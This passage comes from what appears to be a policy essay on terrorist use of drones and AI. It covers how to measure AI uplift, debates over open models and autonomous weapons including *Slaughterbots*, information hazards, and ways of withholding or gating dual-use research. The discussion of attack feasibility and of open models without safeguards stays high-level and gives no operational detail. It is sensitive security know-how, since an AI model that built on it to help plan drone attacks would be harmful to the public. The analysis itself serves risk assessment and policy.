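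6. **State the assumptions.** The most important one here is that lethal materials remain hard to get. Another is that coding help doesn't replace repeated testing with a real aircraft.

On these assumptions, the marginal risk is probably small from a lone actor with no explosives and likely larger from an armed group that has munitions but few programmers. The risk from such a group could grow quickly, since AI agents can already do much of the programming it needs.

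Most claims about AI and weapons are weakest at the fourth step. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues reviewed research on several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found too little evidence to establish how much risk open models added. The method can also miss a gradual increase in risk if assessors update the baseline with every new model. OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline avoids this problem.

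A controlled uplift study could supply better evidence without teaching anyone to build a weapon. Researchers could ask novices to program a simulated drone to survey a field, randomly assigning half to use an AI model and the other half to use only a search engine and ordinary software. If 10 percent succeeded without the model and 20 percent with it, the study would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A large AI company could afford that. The study would measure only programming skill, though, so a doubled success rate would not mean twice as many attacks. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's framework requires such a study for conventional weapons.

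Individual criminal cases are weak evidence of how much chatbots help attackers. Indian investigators reportedly allege that a man accused over a bombing in Delhi in November 2025 used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn about making an explosive device. Even if this is true, the case can't show whether he would have managed without ChatGPT.

### Open models and attackers who accept imprecision

In *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, Fishman (2026) thinks AI developers and security experts pay too little attention to attacks that fall short of catastrophe. He used to lead Facebook's work against terrorist groups and discloses that he now helps run Cinder, which sells safety services to AI companies. The article appeared in War on the Rocks, an American security publication, in March 2026, but he wrote most of it in late 2024.

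Fishman argues that armies dislike autonomous weapons because they may hit the wrong target, waste expensive equipment or cause a political scandal. Terrorists often care less about these risks, so a free AI model that is too unreliable for an army may be good enough for them. Such a model can also run on a fairly simple device, where no company can monitor its use, and people can retrain it for harmful purposes. Fishman expects attacks that use AI in this way within the next few years, probably with drones.

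Fishman recognises that terrorists don't always adopt new technology quickly. In 2007 he and his colleagues at West Point, the American military academy, wondered why al-Qaeda wasn't making more use of social media. Within about three years, militants were adopting it in earnest. But opening an account takes only a few minutes and is much easier than obtaining explosives for a weapon, so terrorists would probably adopt autonomous weapons more slowly than they adopted social media.

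In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a study for CSIS, Byman and Subrahmanian (2026) think AI is unlikely to transform terrorism overnight. They expect "a modest increase in the competence of lower-level actors" rather than a dramatic rise in sophisticated attacks. AI can organise information and suggest solutions, but untrained attackers still panic, make mistakes and mishandle logistics. More ambitious operations also need money, trust and experience. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* (2026), an article in West Point's counter-terrorism journal, similarly finds limited evidence that generative AI significantly improves terrorists' operational capability.

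The two CSIS authors warn that many independent developers of open models have little incentive to add safeguards. In May 2026 they counted 368,944 text-generating models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. That number overstates the choice available to an attacker, since many of these models are slightly altered copies of others. But a single capable model without safeguards would be enough, so removing most of the copies would achieve little.

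Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the two sides are discussing different kinds of AI. Fishman is mainly concerned with software inside a weapon, which could replace some of a pilot's skill. Byman and Subrahmanian mostly discuss chatbots that advise a person, who must still carry out the attack. Their timescales also differ. AI could contribute to an attack in three years without transforming terrorism overnight. All three expect weaker actors to improve, and Byman and Subrahmanian agree that small gains matter where lone actors are already dangerous or a group already attacks often.

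CSIS and Fishman differ more on how much skill matters compared with other factors. The failed plots outside war zones favour the CSIS view for now, because better software would not have supplied explosives or kept informants away. Fishman's argument is stronger for armed groups, which often have explosives and can tolerate many misses. It would gain much more support if a lone actor killed people with a drone that guided itself, particularly if the attacker had little technical training.

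Capability thresholds also have limited effect on software that runs onboard a drone. The software that lets a drone recognise and follow an object can be far smaller than the models that OpenAI and Anthropic test. If the companies added drones to their frameworks, they could reduce the help that their own models give with writing such software, but this would not affect programs that people can already download. Fishman wants researchers to include open models in their risk tests, and the companies that host these models to look for signs of abuse. He accepts that this wouldn't stop terrorists from running a model on their own computers, so he also wants likely targets to prepare physical and electronic defences.

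## Does public discussion of these capabilities add to the risk?

Fishman published his warning about terrorists and unreliable AI on a public website, where terrorists can also read it. Most threat reports, news stories and research papers about drones are also public, so some might help or encourage the people they warn about. The risk depends on what a publication contains and how much of it potential attackers already know.

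### Ideas, details and attention

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He divides these hazards partly by what the information gives an attacker.

An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without detailed instructions. Someone with the right training may need nothing more, and sometimes learning that something is possible is enough. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus or the blueprint of a bomb. An attention hazard comes from pointing to something that is already public. There are so many ways to do harm that an attacker has to search for an effective one, and a discussion that singles out a few methods shortens that search.

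| Publication | Idea | Details | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| News story about an attack | Only if the method is new | Usually few | High, because it reaches the most people |
| Threat report | Usually low | Depends on how fully it describes weaknesses | High, because it shows which methods experts fear |
| Research paper | Possible, if the result is new | Some, depending on how fully it explains the method | Low, unless journalists report it |
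| Code release | Usually low | High, because the code is the detail in working form | Low, unless many people hear of it |

Threat reports are the most awkward of these because correctly identifying the most dangerous methods helps attackers as well as governments. Bostrom warns that the better defenders focus their discussions on their greatest weaknesses, the more an adversary can learn from the conclusions.

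Bostrom's paper classifies these harms. It doesn't measure how common or serious they are, or weigh them against the benefits of information, so it can't settle whether a given article should be published.

### Al-Qaeda and the warnings about biological weapons

The best evidence that warnings can attract attackers comes from a different field, biological weapons. In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote in a memo that his side had become aware of these weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern about how easy they were to make. A *Wall Street Journal* reporter found the memo on a computer he bought in Kabul in 2001. Al-Qaeda started a small biological weapons programme and recruited scientists, but there is no sign that it had a usable weapon when the United States invaded Afghanistan.

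This was an attention hazard. Several states had built biological weapons long before 1999, and Aum Shinrikyo had tried to. By Zawahiri's account, the warnings persuaded him that the subject deserved effort, but didn't teach al-Qaeda how to make anything.

The memo is only one document, and Zawahiri may have exaggerated how much the enemy's fear influenced him, because he was making the case for a new project to a colleague and that fear was a good selling point. He might also have reached the same idea without the warnings, since Aum's attack on the Tokyo subway had been worldwide news four years earlier.

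The claim that such weapons were easy to make seems to have impressed him, and al-Qaeda's lack of success suggests that the claim was misleading. Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information, so an exaggerated claim of ease doesn't strictly qualify. It can still attract attackers, although it may also lead them to waste their time.

Writers on drones often claim that a weapon is within reach of any motivated individual. Adding that most known plots outside war zones have failed makes the account more accurate and less encouraging to would-be attackers.

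### What could one more article add?

The idea of attacking with a drone is already widely known. Islamic State's supporters have circulated drone manuals on encrypted messaging channels since April 2024, according to Dass, and the group released posters that year urging drone attacks on the Paris Olympics. Russian and Ukrainian units constantly post videos of their drone strikes, which news outlets and social media accounts spread further.

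One more article therefore gives the idea to very few people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people in a country would consider an attack of some kind, and that an article reaches 2 percent of those who have never thought of using a drone. If 100 of the 1,000 have already thought of it, the article gives the idea to 18 people, and if 950 have, to one. The second case is probably much closer to the truth in 2026, and that person would still need lethal materials and a way to avoid the police.

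The calculation doesn't apply to details. Someone who has known about drone attacks for years may be stuck on one practical problem, and an article that solved it could help many of the 950. Existing manuals weaken this concern, but they can be wrong, and a careful explanation by an expert might correct their mistakes.

It also doesn't account for attention, since a person can know of a method for years and take it seriously only after a week of headlines. It is hard to say whether such publicity would lead to more deaths. Skyler Philippi, for example, had talked about a mass shooting before he chose the drone plot that failed. Publicity may save lives if it draws a would-be gunman towards a harder plan, but it could also draw someone from a hopeless plan to a workable one.

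War footage probably makes drones look more effective than they are, because military units have little reason to publish their misses. Someone who has watched many successful strikes online might learn from a sober article that most missions with small, cheap FPV drones fail.

An article can also add risk by collecting facts that were previously scattered. Choussat (2026) argues in a newsletter on AI that most of the technology for miniature autonomous weapons already exists, and discusses the limits of drone defences and the use of drones as weapons of mass destruction. The basic idea had been public for at least nine years by then, but a survey of what defences can't do still saves an attacker some work, even if every item in it was already public.

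Such a survey also shows defenders what to fix. Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends on which of them can act on it sooner. A well-funded government may close a gap that a lone actor could never have used, but an armed group may exploit one before a poor country can afford to respond.

### The dispute over *Slaughterbots*

The best-known public warning about autonomous drones is *Slaughterbots*, a film less than eight minutes long. It was released in November 2017 with funding from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. In the film, a company's chief executive presents a tiny drone that recognises a person's face and kills them. Terrorists soon get the weapons, and mass killings follow around the world.

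Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had the idea for the film. He told Crowder (2017) in an interview for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that researchers were failing to explain the risk to the public and officials. A senior American defence official had once assured him that autonomous weapons would not take over the world like the machines in the *Terminator* films, but that was not his concern.

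Russell worried that once software makes the decision to kill, an attacker no longer needs pilots and can launch as many weapons as they can buy. He compared this with Google, which can serve a billion customers without a billion employees. He considered weapons that scale this way to be weapons of mass destruction, and the film was meant to make that clear while diplomats in Geneva were discussing autonomous weapons.

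He also wanted to correct the belief that such weapons were decades away. He thought they needed good engineering but no scientific breakthrough, and guessed that a crash wartime programme could mass-produce them in less than two years. Russell (2022) later recalled that arms control campaigners had said the weapons were 20 to 30 years away, while his colleagues in robotics were saying 18 months at most.

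Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, agreed that the technology was feasible but thought the film's story was not. In CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he called the film excellent propaganda and a miserable failure as an argument for a ban. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), an opinion article that sides with Scharre, quotes the four assumptions he found behind the story:

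- Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- There is no effective defence against them.
- Governments can't keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can launch large, coordinated attacks.

Scharre considered these assumptions questionable at best and "completely fanciful" at worst. He was especially dismissive of the second because the US government was already developing several ways to stop small drones, and he thought chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. He told Breaking Defense (2019) that a growing threat gives people more reason to invest in countermeasures.

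Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark published a point-by-point reply in early 2018. In his interview with Crowder, Russell had already rejected the optimism about defences, saying he knew of no effective defence against very large swarms even though the Pentagon had been looking for one for more than a decade. Crowder suggested that armies could send up swarms of their own, and Russell answered that they would have to station defensive swarms nearly everywhere someone might attack.

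Scharre is right that a simple barrier can protect a particular place from small drones, but Russell is right that a government can't protect every street and park. The wars since then don't settle the disagreement, because they have mostly involved drones with human pilots.

Scharre and Russell agree more about terrorists than the titles of their articles suggest. Scharre accepts that the technology to turn hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons is "too ubiquitous to stop". Russell told Breaking Defense that the real barrier is mass production. His model for a treaty is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which hasn't stopped everyone from making chemical weapons but has kept large quantities off the market. It has done so partly because chemical companies have to check their customers and report large orders. Both men therefore expect a few crude weapons to get through whatever governments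 do. They disagree about whether governments will build advanced ones in huge numbers and then lose control of them.

In his last contribution, CNAS's *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), Scharre acknowledged that people who agree about what is technically possible can still disagree about what will happen, for reasons that have as much to do with politics and institutions as with engineering.

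In the same article, Scharre predicted that non-state groups would carry out more drone attacks, and that these would be larger and more autonomous, but probably not on a scale that justified the term "weapons of mass destruction". He has been right so far. Russell has been partly right about mass production, because governments now order small armed drones by the million, although people steer most of them. The attack in the film would require those drones to become autonomous and then reach terrorists in large numbers, so the absence of such an attack doesn't show that Russell was wrong about what could follow.

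Russell also told Crowder that he saw no real reason for a group making only a few dozen drones to make them autonomous, because human pilots would do better. In his view, autonomy becomes necessary only when someone wants to launch tens of thousands. A viewer of the film would hardly guess this. His argument supports the view that autonomy adds little for small groups, but it assumes that the group has enough pilots, and a lone actor has one at most. Autonomy could therefore help small groups more than Russell allowed, without giving them anything like the swarms in the film.

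It is hard to tell whether *Slaughterbots* added to the danger. Its drones were computer-generated and it gave no instructions, so it created no data hazard. But it presented an idea to millions of people in a frightening form. Bostrom calls the risk from such vivid presentations an evocation hazard, because they can affect people in ways that dry prose would not. No recorded drone attack resembles the film.

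The benefits of public discussion are also hard to demonstrate. The film drew attention to the Geneva talks, but nine years later they have not produced a treaty. It also led to a detailed public argument between two well-informed sides, which could not have happened if Russell had shared his concerns only with officials.

### The case for restraint and the case for openness

The argument for restraint starts from the fact that an author who waits can still publish later, but nobody can take back a publication. When the risk is unclear, this is a reason to wait.

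Leaving out only the technical details also does little harm to public discussion. A legislator deciding whether to pay for police training needs to know who has attacked with drones, how often and with what result, but doesn't need to know how to arm one. A technical passage that adds nothing to an article's argument isn't worth even a tiny risk. Scott Stewart follows this approach when he refuses to describe possible attacks on infrastructure and aviation.

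Silence about the whole subject would do much more harm. Stadium managers, local police chiefs and members of parliament all have to prepare for drones, and most of them can't read classified reports. Congress extended counter-drone powers to American local police through a public law, which would have been difficult to pass without public discussion of the threat.

Secrecy also makes bad claims harder to check. Scheu and Bleek could trace the story of Aum's helicopters back to a single solid source only because the dozens of works that repeated it were public. Nobody outside government can do the same for a classified estimate, and official warnings about drones have been wrong before. If independent researchers stopped discussing the threat, the public would still hear about it from companies that sell protection.

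Bostrom describes a related problem, in which serious academics fear for their reputations and so avoid subjects that attract cranks. Something similar could happen with drone terrorism if researchers came to think that responsible people don't write about it. The remaining literature would be worse, and probably more alarmist.

Clumsy attempts to suppress information can draw attention to it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. An adversary who notices a government trying to conceal an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable.

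These two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because the argument for restraint is strongest about technical details and the argument for openness is strongest about evidence and policy. They do conflict when defenders need the same detail that would help an attacker, such as a flaw in a drone detection system. Computer security researchers usually deal with this by telling the manufacturer first and publishing after it has had time to fix the flaw. That works when an update can fix the problem, but it offers little to a town with no detection equipment.

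### Withholding, gating and screening

Researchers can warn about a dangerous capability while withholding details that would help someone reproduce it. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that they had changed a drug-discovery program to look for poisonous molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours it generated 40,000, including a known nerve agent. They published the result to warn their profession but withheld important details. Righetti and Boulanin offer this approach as a model for robotics.

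Urbina and colleagues reduced the data hazard but not the idea hazard, since any specialist who read the article learned that the method worked. They evidently thought the warning justified that risk. Withholding details most hinders novices, who can't fill the gaps themselves, so it would do more against a lone actor with little training than against an armed group with engineers.

Righetti and Boulanin treat openness as a continuum with several other positions along it. In a staged release, developers publish one part at a time and watch for misuse before publishing the next. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model, releasing larger and larger versions over about nine months. With controlled access, only people who identify themselves and accept certain conditions can use the work. A developer can also release a version with fewer functions.

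Staged release depends on misuse appearing quickly. Islamic State used drones for about two years before arming them, so a developer who released navigation software in stages over nine months might have seen nothing wrong and published the rest. Staged release would work better with the records of misuse that Righetti and Boulanin recommend.

They suggest that public software libraries restrict access to high-risk code. Users would prove who they are and state what they want the code for, as customers already do when they order synthetic genes. These checks can discourage casual misuse and leave investigators a record. They are much weaker against an organised group, which can find a member with a respectable job to make the request, and a single user who passes the code on can defeat them entirely.

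The main preprint servers for biology and medicine, which host papers that no journal has reviewed yet, check submissions for material that could threaten health or security before posting them. Righetti and Boulanin found no equivalent for robotics papers. They suggest that professional bodies sort robotics research into levels of risk, roughly as laboratories do with dangerous microbes. Low-risk work would face no extra requirements, medium-risk work some screening or gating, and high-risk work further safeguards. Mainstream journals and conferences would refuse work that the profession considers unacceptable.

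Righetti and Boulanin recognise that companies, laboratories or governments might use safety as an excuse to keep research to themselves, so they want clear rules that the whole profession has helped to write. They also think closing robotics research indiscriminately would be very damaging. Most of it has nothing to do with weapons, and shared code lets people reproduce results and find faults.

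### When one holder decides for everyone

Careful rules achieve little if only some of the people who have the same information follow them. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. When any member of a group can act alone, whoever views the action most favourably decides for everyone, and that person may have made the largest mistake in judging it.

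Suppose that $n$ laboratories hold a result that none of them should publish, and that each has an independent chance $p$ of wrongly deciding that it should. The chance that at least one publishes is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If 11 laboratories each have an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding to publish, the chance that at least one publishes is 69 percent. If they decided by majority vote, the chance of publishing would fall to about 0.03 percent. Among real laboratories, a vote would still reduce the risk, but by less than this, because they share assumptions and would often make the same mistake.

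The paper's main recommendation is that people in this position give weight to what the others would decide, instead of relying only on their own judgement. A researcher could start by asking colleagues with the same result why they haven't published it. If they considered the risk and held back, that is evidence for waiting.

The same arithmetic applies when any one reviewer can veto a paper. If each of 11 reviewers had a 10 percent chance of wrongly objecting to a useful paper, there would be a 69 percent chance that at least one of them blocked it. A good screening system would therefore not let a single person approve a dangerous paper or stop a harmless one.

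Bayizere (2026), in *DroneShield-AI*, made the opposite choice from Urbina and colleagues. Bayizere, an independent researcher in Rwanda, developed software that detects drones by combining radio, sound and video, and released the code, trained models and simulated flight data. Bayizere acknowledges that the work is dual-use but argues that the benefits of wider access to protective technology outweigh the small added risk from a system that only detects. The paper cites a drone strike that killed a UNICEF worker in Goma, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, in March 2026, when the area had no drone detection system.

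This is a reasonable argument for that kind of software. A detector can't fly a drone or hurt anyone, and Bayizere puts the cost of the equipment at about $500 to $780, which places with no protection might be able to afford. There is still some risk, because attackers can also study a public detector. The paper doesn't estimate the benefit or the risk, and one person alone decided to release the software, which is the situation the unilateralist's curse describes. Getting two or three outside opinions before the release would have taken very little effort.

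Openness has made the software's performance easier to judge. The first version of the paper reported that the combined system detected drones with 96.1 percent accuracy. After finishing and testing the software, Bayizere added notes explaining that the combination had no valid accuracy figure, because the radio, sound and video data came from separate collections rather than the same flights. The sound detector alone scored 98.1 percent, but a very simple method scored 93.3 percent on the same recordings, probably because both could partly tell which collection a recording came from.

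Bayizere found these problems without outside help but invites others to rerun the tests, which anyone can now do. Buyers of closed commercial detectors usually have to trust the company's figures.
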